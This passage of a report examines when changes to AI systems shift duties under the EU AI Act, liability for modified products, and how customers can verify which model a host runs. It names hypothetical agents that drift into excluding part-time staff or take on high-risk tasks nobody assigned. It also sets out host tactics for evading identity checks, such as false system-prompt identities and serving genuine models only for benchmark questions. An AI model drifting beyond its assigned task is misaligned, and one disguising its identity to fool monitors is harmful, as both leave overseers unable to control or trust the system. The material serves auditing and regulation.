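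Few employers will come close. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens of appraisals would take about

**6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations**

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 500,000 times as many as the employer's change took. The employer would not be the provider of the model, but it could still be the provider of the promotion tool.

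Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who are compliance professionals, object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that a modification can use little computing power and still substantially change a model's risks. They also doubt that companies further down the chain can measure computing power reliably, though the Commission provides substitute thresholds for companies that can't estimate how much was used to train the original model.

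#### A replaced underlying model

If the software firm replaces the language model inside the tool, the provider's duties stay with the firm because it is already the provider. It may still need a new conformity assessment, which in CERRE's view depends on whether it anticipated the replacement in its first one. If the employer replaces the model, choosing among those the firm tested is a planned change, but connecting an untested one probably makes the employer the provider.

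The supplier's version names are a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed. When applying the rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission treats every version that one company develops from the same large pre-training run as the same model. A new version can therefore be legally the same model and still rank employees differently. That rule doesn't excuse the software firm from retesting its own product. When the supplier hosts the model, the firm may not know that it has changed.

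#### A new prompt with added tools

An administrator rewrites the tool's system prompt, the standing instructions to its language model, and lets the tool search absence records and email managers. This is almost certainly not a significant modification of the general-purpose model. Endal and colleagues report an analysis by the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who group changes to models by type. In their analysis, fine-tuning can be a substantial change, but changes that don't affect the model's risks or purpose probably aren't.

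The promotion tool is treated differently because it is a high-risk system rather than a model. CERRE lists added tools, new data sources and revised prompts that unlock new capabilities among the changes that may affect compliance. Rewording the prompt to shorten the explanations is unlikely to be a substantial modification, though someone should check that the rankings stay the same. Giving the tool access to absence records is much more serious, since it could start to penalise people for being ill. Unless the original provider planned for that change, the employer should expect to become the provider.

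#### Use for dismissals

The employer decides to use the scores to choose whom to dismiss. Promotion and dismissal both come under point 4(b) of Annex III, and CERRE considers it ambiguous whether expanding the purpose within a single listed use is a significant enough change. However, the definition of substantial modification refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. If the software firm assessed its tool only for promotions, adapting it for dismissals seems to modify that purpose.

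The employer could dismiss the 20 people at the bottom of the existing promotion ranking without adapting the tool. It's doubtful that this is "a change to an AI system". It could be misuse instead, which would leave the software firm as provider and the employer in breach of its duty to follow the instructions. That would be an odd result, because an employer that carefully adapts and tests the tool would take on more duties than one that misuses it.

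The old evidence helps little either way, because the provider measured only how well the tool places deserving people near the top of the ranking. A tool can do that well and still order the bottom almost at random.

| Change | Do the provider's duties move to the employer? | Evidence to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | No, if the provider assessed that range; otherwise unsettled | Selection rates by group; robustness near the new threshold |
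| Fine-tuning by the employer | Probably, unless it follows a planned procedure | Checks on the new training data; accuracy, robustness and results by group |
| Replaced model | Not if the provider replaces it; probably if the employer connects an untested one | Nearly all performance and security tests; documentation from the new supplier |
| New prompt with added tools | Probably, if the tools provide new data or powers | Security tests, access permissions, oversight and logging; effect on rankings |
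| Use for dismissals | Probably, if the employer adapts the tool; unsettled if it only reuses the ranking | Risk file, accuracy at the bottom of the ranking, oversight measures, instructions |

An employer that becomes the provider remains the deployer. It must also update the technical documentation, carry out the self-assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and set up post-market monitoring.

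### When no single change is large enough

CERRE is also concerned about changes that look harmless individually. It gives the example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. A "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the two systems that use the score may receive inputs outside the range their makers tested. The ward alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed them and no vendor has made a substantial modification.

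A series of updates to one system can have the same effect. Suppose each update to the promotion tool lowers the share of deserving candidates it finds by one percentage point, and the firm treats a loss of two points as significant. After ten updates the share has fallen from 80% to 70%, but no single update has caused a loss the firm would treat as significant.

CERRE suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to companies' costs. A cheaper safeguard would be to compare every release with the version originally assessed, rather than with the previous release. In the example, the third update would then exceed the limit. The comparison works only if the firm has kept the original results and a test set it hasn't used for training.

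The study makes six recommendations in all:

1. Give companies workable criteria for when a change affects compliance, with lists of changes that do and do not count, written for engineers as well as lawyers.
2. Clarify when a change of purpose is significant, and keep routine updates outside the regime.
3. Explain how the rules apply to general-purpose systems and agents, which have no assessed baseline to compare a change with.
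4. Settle when a trial on real users is still testing and when it counts as release. Many companies route some users to a new version to compare it with the old one.
5. Specify what companies in the supply chain must tell each other.
6. Align terms such as "safety component" across EU product laws.

The first would help most with the five cases above, since much of their uncertainty comes from not knowing what a provider has to foresee. The second needs more caution. Treating every update as substantial would discourage companies from fixing faults, but "routine" describes how often a company makes a change. Retraining a promotion tool every quarter can be routine and still harm one group of employees. The study belongs to a series of papers that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in light rules for updates. CERRE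 states that these members bear no responsibility for its contents.

### Agents whose behaviour shifts in use

AI agents plan and carry out a series of actions using software tools, with limited human involvement. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

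An agent's behaviour can change while its model's parameters stay the same. The agent may store notes from earlier tasks, adjust its plan when an action fails, or receive different results from the tools it uses. For example, an agent that handles promotions might learn from managers' replies that they rarely object when it leaves out part-time staff, and start leaving those staff out by default. The software firm has released no update, so there is no obvious moment to ask whether the system has been substantially modified.

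The provider has to distinguish the adaptation it anticipated from changes its assessment didn't cover. If it can't trace how the agent's behaviour changed, it can't do this, and it has no good basis for declaring that the agent still performs consistently. This part of the argument is persuasive, and it applies equally to robustness tests, because results from an agent with an empty memory may be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves six months later.

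The conclusion does not mean that all high-risk agents are unlawful. A provider could make the drift at least partly traceable by limiting what the agent remembers, restricting its tools, logging changes to its memory and repeating the original tests at intervals. Nannini and colleagues want providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, which would also show them what to log.

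CERRE raises the related problem of an agent that takes on a high-risk task nobody assigned to it. A general office agent asked to "sort out the team's workload" might start allocating tasks based on each employee's past performance, which is another use listed in point 4(b). Article 25 refers to someone who modifies the system's purpose, and in this case it is hard to say who that is.

### Have the Commission's guidelines appeared?

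The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, but apparently neither set had been published by early December 2026. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reports that the Commission expected to develop several sets of guidelines this year. According to the Commission's draft on high-risk classification, published in May, separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation and will give more detail on the three triggers.

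The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that changes to an AI system have no legal consequences in principle, but that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate changes in their risk management. It adds that a substantial modification may require a new assessment, but doesn't explain how to recognise one. Until the Commission gives more detailed advice, a company that decides a change is not substantial should record its reasons and keep the test results that support them.

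### What the supplier of a general-purpose model must document

A software firm that builds its promotion tool on another company's model needs information from that company. Article 53 of the Act requires the model's supplier to keep technical documentation for the AI Office and to give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. These duties have applied since August 2025, long before the high-risk rules.

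Annex XII lists the minimum information for those firms. It includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not expressly include robustness results. The software firm would learn from this information how long a personnel file the model can read, but not how often a misspelt job title changes the answer. The firm has to test that itself and should do so in the finished tool.

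Suppliers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of these duties. A company that modifies a model enough to become its provider has to document only the modification. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, this could mean adding details of the new data sources and methods to the original documentation.

Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

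For the promotion tool, a useful agreement would identify the exact model version, require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing it and to report newly discovered failures, and allow the firm to test a replacement alongside the old version. The article includes none of these terms and leaves the details to the parties. A small software firm is unlikely to win many concessions from a large model company. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 and struggled to get the documentation it needed from OpenAI.

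The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could help smaller firms. CERRE points out that a supplier can avoid the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) by ruling out high-risk uses, but Article 25(4) has no such exemption. It is therefore unclear whether a supplier that forbids high-risk use must still help a customer that has built its model into a high-risk product.

### Who pays when a modified product injures someone?

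The AI Act determines who must produce evidence for the authorities, but liability to people injured by defective products falls under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive applies, through national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless.

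The directive would do little for an engineer who loses only a promotion. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination or lost pay alone. Medical software is a better example. Suppose a company buys a program that reads chest scans, fine-tunes it on images from its own clinics without the maker's agreement, and sells the altered version to hospitals, where it misses a patient's tumour.

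The company is liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the program outside the original maker's control and then made it available or put it into service. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law, so the AI Act's definition may apply here too. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. It isn't clear whether a hospital that modifies a program only for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

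The company can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the program its modification did not affect. To prove this, it needs a record of exactly what it changed and, preferably, test results from before and after the change.

Under the AI Act, the original maker of a substantially modified system stops being its provider, but under the directive it can remain liable for a defect that results from a modification it authorised or consented to, because that modification is still within its control. A software firm that invites customers to fine-tune its product should therefore test what happens when they do.

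The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is difficult without access to the company's files. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The patient might obtain a provider's test logs this way.

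The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use.

Under the second presumption, a missing robustness test could seriously hurt the company in court. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, if the patient can show that the altered program did not meet it, the company would have to prove that the program was not defective. The directive's recitals give the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions.

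Courts must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This will probably matter a good deal for AI, since few patients can explain why a neural network overlooked a tumour. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A signed and dated test report on the altered program would help it do that, whereas the original maker's report would only describe the version the hospital used before the change.

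## Hosted models: proving which model is running

A company that fine-tunes a product knows that the product has changed. The software firm behind the promotion tool may not know when the language model that reads its appraisals changes, if the model runs on another company's servers, because the firm only sends text and receives text back. The employer may not even know who runs the model.

The host, the company that runs the servers, controls the model's weights and numerical precision, the software around the model, and the settings for choosing each word. It sometimes adds a system prompt of its own. A change to any of these can alter the promotion ranking after the firm has finished its robustness tests. Two incidents in 2025, one accidental and one apparently deliberate, show how this happens.

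### Three bugs behind Claude

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the company's infrastructure.

The first was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spreads work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some customers had many bad answers while others had none. The error was rarer on Amazon's Bedrock service,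 where the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

The second bug was a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in the answer to an English question. The third appeared when new code for choosing the next token exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause. Anthropic reports the share of affected requests only for the routing error.

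Anthropic checks its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, but these missed the decline. The results were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss it. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

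A customer would have had even less chance of noticing. If the software firm had checked Sonnet 4 with 250 independent requests in mid-August, at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, an average of two would have gone to the wrong servers. The chance that none would have is 13% (0.992²⁵⁰).

### An unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

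xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but it acknowledged that the person responsible had got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised further checks on its employees. SpaceDaily reports that it also planned to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a monitoring team that works around the clock. It was not the first such case. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions an incident in February that xAI had likewise blamed on an unauthorised change, and notes that the prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

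Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read the approved text but doesn't show that the servers use it. Users noticed the change to Grok because the answers were bizarre. If someone changed a promotion tool's prompt to prefer candidates with unbroken employment, the rankings would still look plausible.

| Incident | What changed | Would a checksum of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing error | Which servers handled the request | Not if both groups of servers held the same weights |
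| Claude, stray characters | Server configuration | No |
| Claude, wrong tokens | Code for choosing tokens, and the compiler's treatment of it | No |
| Grok | System prompt | No |

### Comparing the answers

A customer who can't inspect the host's servers can still compare the hosted model's output with that of a trusted model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference model, such as published weights running on the customer's own machine, then tests whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same distribution.

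Exact matching would not work, because these models choose words partly at random. The test instead counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, and calculates:

**distance = average match within the reference + average match within the host's answers − 2 × average match between the two**

Suppose two answers from the reference match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host, but an answer from each matches in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

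In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included lower numerical precision and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-made). The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then used the test on 31 endpoints (a company's online access points for particular models) in the summer of 2024. Nine companies ran the endpoints, each of which offered one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (35%) gave answers whose distribution differed from that of Meta's weights, some by as much as a different model's would. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses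 that Liang co-founded Together AI.

A difference does not necessarily mean worse performance. On a programming task, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. But customers usually had no warning of any difference, since only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could alter the outputs.

If the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights secret, the software firm has no independent copy to compare with the service. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, that a customer can only compare such a service with the service's past answers. The firm should therefore collect a reference sample of answers on the day it runs its robustness tests. Comparing later answers with this sample can show that the service has changed, but not that it was the advertised model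 to begin with.

Some hosts also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests a single token repeatedly and tracks the average log probabilities. It can detect one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier tests, so a customer could run it every day. However, it works only if the host returns log probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed hosts in March 2025 and found that OpenAI returned them for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

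### How a host can avoid detection

Larger models cost more to run, so a dishonest host has a reason to substitute a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested several ways a host could do this and avoid detection. When the host lowered the model's precision, programs that try to recognise a model by its style did no better than chance. Asking the model what it is didn't help either, because the host can put a false identity in the system prompt. A host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

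Replacing a model for only some requests is harder to detect than replacing it completely. When 20% of the answers came from a lower-precision model and 80% from the real one, the two-sample test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. This suggests the test might have missed Claude's routing error, which affected at most 16% of requests, although misrouting a request is a different kind of change from lowering a model's precision.

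Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, offer a better test for mixing. They ask the service for random numbers or strings, which language models generate with characteristic biases. Suppose a share ε of requests goes to a substitute, and each answer from the substitute has a probability q of being one the real model would almost never give. The chance of seeing no such answer in m requests is

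**(1 − εq)ᵐ**

If the host diverts 10% of requests and q is 0.8, the tester needs 36 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one telltale answer. When the diverted share is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of requests needed. If the two models are too similar to produce telltale answers, halving the share roughly quadruples the number.

With 80 requests and 30% of them diverted, the method detected the substitution 85% of the time and wrongly flagged about 1.7% of samples with no substitution. These rates cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that were distinct enough to test. The rest were mostly closely related models, which are the most tempting substitutes.

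Substitution also happens outside the laboratory. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three services, and 11 did not match the advertised model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the three resellers. The researchers caution that a match with another model supports a suspicion of substitution but doesn't confirm it, and that a service that passes may later change its model.

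### Honest hosts also fail

These tests also detect differences between honest hosts. In the random-number study, Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same open model and could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of companies, because they used different precision or low-level software.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *CertClaim* how serious this can be for services that run coding agents. They applied six existing tests to honest services running the open model Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. Three of the tests, including the two-sample test and the random-number test, flagged every service that had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some permitted configuration changes altered the agent's behaviour more than swapping in a modified copy of the model did, so a test tolerant enough to accept those changes would also accept the modified copies.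 Collecting more data made the false alarms more frequent.

One solution is to include the permitted configurations in the host's claim. The tester collects reference data for each one and rejects the claim only if no single permitted configuration explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the false alarm rate from 68.6% to 1.4% on the same kind of evidence. The method works only if the host discloses what it may change and the tester can run the real model in every listed configuration.

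Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If the software firm tests an unchanged model every week using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). The firm needs a stricter threshold, or a rule that a second test must confirm any alarm.

Even a well-designed output test provides only evidence of which model is running. *AgentProv* (2026), which identifies models by the software tools they choose, acknowledges that no test of this kind can prove the model's identity without access to the weights.

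### Proof from the host, step by step

A host that wants to prove what it runs can use cryptography and protected hardware. The details vary, but the process has five steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of each file that defines the model, including the weights and the configuration. A hash is a checksum designed so that no one can feasibly find another file with the same value.
2. The developer signs the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed them and that they haven't changed.
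3. The host loads the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated and encrypted area of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The hardware measures the software at launch by hashing it.
4. The chip signs those measurements with a key that never leaves it. This signed statement is the attestation. It includes a fresh random number from the customer, so the host can't reuse an old one.
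5. The customer checks the chip's signature and compares the hashes with those of the version that passed the assessment.

The second step is model signing. It is most useful when the software firm downloads a model and runs it itself, because the firm can check whether anyone tampered with the file in transit. It is much less useful for a hosted model, since a valid signature on a file doesn't show which file the server loaded. A host could also sign a receipt for every answer, but *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that the receipt would come from the party the customer is trying to check.

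The third step must connect the measured software to the weights, which hosts usually load separately because the files are large. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). A loading program compares the files with these hashes and won't start the model if any differ. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an alternative for secret weights, in which the server hashes whatever it loaded and adds the result to the attestation. The customer can trust that hash only if the server's code is open to inspection.

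An attestation can also cover a particular answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) links the hashes of the model, the input and the system prompt to the output. To show which model and instructions produced each employee's score, an employer could then keep stronger evidence than an ordinary log.

### Connecting the model to its test results

Knowing the hash of a running model is useful only if the same hash appears in a test report. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links the two even when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer sends its encrypted model to a trusted execution environment and the auditor sends its encrypted test, so neither sees what the other sent. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record of the result and the hashes of the model and the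 test. When someone uses the model, another trusted execution environment checks that the model's hash matches the record before answering.

The prototype ran three safety benchmarks on a small Llama model using ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). It produced fewer than two tokens a second, which the researchers attribute mostly to the ordinary processors. They expect that a version on suitable GPUs would cost about five times as much as unprotected use.

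They also had to reduce the model's precision to fit it into memory. Their system lets a developer have a reduced model tested and present the result as an approximation of the full model's result. On a general knowledge test, the reduced model scored 51.4% and the full-precision model 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in other ways. If a provider uses this approach for a robustness test, a customer should ask for evidence that the approximation holds for the disturbances being tested.

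### Costs and adoption in 2026

Using a protected GPU now reduces performance much less than it used to. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% in throughput on an Nvidia H100 handling 64 requests at once, and about 15% with a single request. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company whose name suggests it has a stake in the result, and they did not measure the overhead of attestation or of starting the protected machine.

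Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need to trust a chip maker. They prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model's weights, but they are still far too slow for everyday use. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the most efficient earlier system it identifies takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt. That system also runs its proof on a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, so an honest host's real answer may not match the proven one.

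*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work by requiring proof for only a random sample of answers. The host publishes a hash of its reference model and, with each answer, commits to a record of the calculations behind it. An auditor can later demand proof for any answer. If a host used another model for 10% of requests and every check on such a request exposed the switch, 50 random checks would catch the host 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). This protects well against routine cheating to save money, but not against a single tampered answer.

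Some large companies already offer attestation or plan to. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Customers can verify the service against that list. According to the paper, Anthropic has published a technical approach to protected hosting. Zhou and colleagues note that Apple's Private Cloud Compute combines attestation with published software images. It is unclear how many customers check these attestations.

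Hardware also limits adoption. *FlashProve-Next* points out that this kind of attestation works only on particular GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. In 2025 Anthropic served Claude on all three kinds of hardware, so an attestation from a GPU server would not have covered requests that ran on TPUs or Trainium. The customer must also trust the chip maker's keys and its defences against physical attacks and information leaks.

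The main obstacle is that the host has to agree. Of the 50 defences Zhou and colleagues examined, ten use cryptography or hardware to protect customers against the host, and a customer can't adopt any of the ten alone. Gao and colleagues' two-sample test was the only check on the model's identity that a customer could run without help.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

For runtime integrity, attestation can show whether the software is the same, but not whether the system is still operating within the conditions its tests covered.

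| What happens after the assessment | Does the attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The host loads different weights | Yes, if the hash covers them |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Only if the attestation covers the prompt |
| The tool gains access to absence records | Only if it covers the list of tools |
| A retrieved document is out of date | No, though a hash of the input can show which text the model read |
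| Managers start writing appraisals differently (drift) | No |
| The approved software contains a bug | No |
| The original robustness test was weak | No |

An attestation that covered the system prompt could have exposed the change to Grok, because the new prompt's hash would not have been on the approved list. But this works only if the person who got around the prompt review could not also edit the list, so different people should control the review and the list.

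It would have helped less with Claude. The stray characters and wrong tokens came from software that Anthropic had deployed, so the servers would have passed a check against the company's current list. A customer that had kept the hashes from its own assessment would have seen that something had changed, but every harmless update would have looked the same. The routing error might have shown up as a different server configuration if the customer had checked every answer, not only the first in a session.

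The last row of the table is the most serious for the promotion tool, because the software firm's random-deletion test provided almost no evidence about people returning from long leave. A perfect attestation would prove only that the employer was using the model that passed this test. That proof might even do harm if a personnel officer mistook it for evidence that the ranking was fair.

Retrieved documents cause a similar problem. Suppose the tool looks up the company's promotion policy before scoring each employee, and someone uploads an old version that requires five years of continuous service. The weights, software and prompt all match their approved hashes, but the scores are wrong. The employer controls the document store, so it has to track the document versions itself.

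### Does any AI law require this proof?

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and rules, including the EU AI Act, China's rules on generative AI and the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. None requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request. The comparison leaves out some AI laws, including those of the US states.

In the AI Act, Article 15(5) comes closest to requiring proof of which model is running. It requires, where appropriate, measures against tampering with training data and pre-trained components. A provider could choose attestation as one of those measures, but the Act doesn't give the customer a right to it. Outside AI law, vehicle rules already require software identifiers.

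The Act nevertheless gives the software firm a strong reason to find out what its host is running. If the host replaces the model without notice, the firm can't judge whether its product has undergone a substantial modification, and its technical documentation may describe a system that no longer exists.

Regulators have good reasons not to make attestation compulsory yet. A mandate would exclude hosts whose chips don't support it and make compliance depend on a few chip makers, and it would not have prevented the bugs in Claude. Regulators could instead require hosts to give every version an exact identifier, include it with each answer and announce changes. This would be cheaper and work on any hardware. It would still depend on the host's honesty, so it would protect customers against silent updates but not against fraud.

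### What a contract can require

Without such a duty, the software firm has to rely on its written agreement with the host, which Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires. Three kinds of terms in that agreement would help most.

Version pinning obliges the host to keep serving one version until an agreed date. The contract has to define "version", because a product name can cover many different configurations. A useful definition would include:

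- the hash of the weights, which the host can supply without revealing them;
- the numerical precision and the tokenizer;
- the default settings for choosing tokens;
- any system prompt or filter that the host adds;
- the version of the software that serves the model.

Few hosts would agree to freeze all of these, since they adjust their servers constantly. The approach in *CertClaim* suggests a compromise, in which the contract lists the configurations the host may use and the firm runs its robustness tests on each. Pinning also preserves known flaws, so the host needs an exception for urgent security fixes, provided it notifies the firm immediately when it makes one.

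Change notices should arrive early enough for the firm to test the new version alongside the old one. If its robustness tests take three weeks, two weeks' notice is not enough. A duty to report only planned changes would not have covered either 2025 incident, because Anthropic didn't know about its bugs and xAI hadn't approved the new prompt. The contract should therefore require the host to report faults and unauthorised changes promptly too, with the dates, the affected versions and, if possible, a list of the customer's own affected requests. An employer that ran its promotion round on 31 August 2025 would need that list to find out which employees' files were affected, because knowing that 16% of requests went wrong in one hour would not identify them.

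Audit rights should let the firm run output tests and keep the results, and give it log probabilities and attestations where the host can produce them. If a test finds an unexplained difference, the firm should be able to demand the relevant deployment records or, if they are confidential, have an independent auditor inspect them. A failed output test should not automatically count as a breach, because honest hosts can fail too. The parties can agree in advance on the kinds of prompts, the threshold and a second test to confirm the result, but the host should not see the exact prompts, since it could treat them differently.

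The employer usually has no contract with the host, so it should require the software firm to pass on every notice from the host about anything that could affect the ranking. It should also ask which company runs the model and how the firm buys access. Otherwise, the firm could switch to a cheap reseller and lose all these protections without changing its own code.

A small firm that has to accept the host's standard terms can still record the model identifier with every score, keep its reference sample and repeat the comparison before each promotion round. If the comparison fails twice, the employer can postpone the round until the firm has repeated its robustness tests.

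## Vehicles: software identity as a legal requirement

Customers of hosted AI models need a contract to find out which software is running, but vehicle law already requires carmakers to keep track of the software in their cars. The AI Act largely leaves vehicles to this older law, which works through type approval. Before a carmaker sells a new type of car, a public authority checks the design and sample vehicles against the rules, and every car produced afterwards must match the approved type.

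This worked well when cars stayed as they left the factory, but a software update can now change the steering or brakes years after approval. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) deals with that problem. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments, including those of Japan and China, write common vehicle rules. It covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. According to *UNECE R156*, a guide from the software company itemis, the Regulation applies to updates made by cable in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

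### Linking software to an approval

Under Regulation 156, the authority first audits the carmaker's software update management system, which is the set of procedures the company uses to check, record and distribute updates. If these are satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then assesses each vehicle type, including its protection against false updates.

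An identifier called the RXSWIN, or RX software identification number, links software to approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. *Software Update Management Systems*, a guide from the testing company UL, gives the example of an identifier for steering software. It begins with "RX79", because Regulation 79 covers steering, and ends with the carmaker's own number for the version.

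For each identifier, the carmaker must keep a register of the relevant software versions and their "integrity validation data", such as checksums or hashes. It must also have a process for verifying that the software on a component matches the register.

### One update, from the engineers to the car

Suppose a carmaker updates its lane-keeping system to handle sharper bends, raising the maximum sideways acceleration from the 2 m/s² given in the approval file to 2.5 m/s².

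The engineers test the new software and identify the systems that interact with it, such as stability control. The carmaker then has to decide whether the update affects the approval. It checks whether the update would change any entry in the approval file, whether the old test results would still cover the car, and whether the update adds or enables a function that the authority did not assess. Here the file would change, so the carmaker must go back to the authority, which can extend the approval or require a new one. The steering software gets a new RXSWIN.

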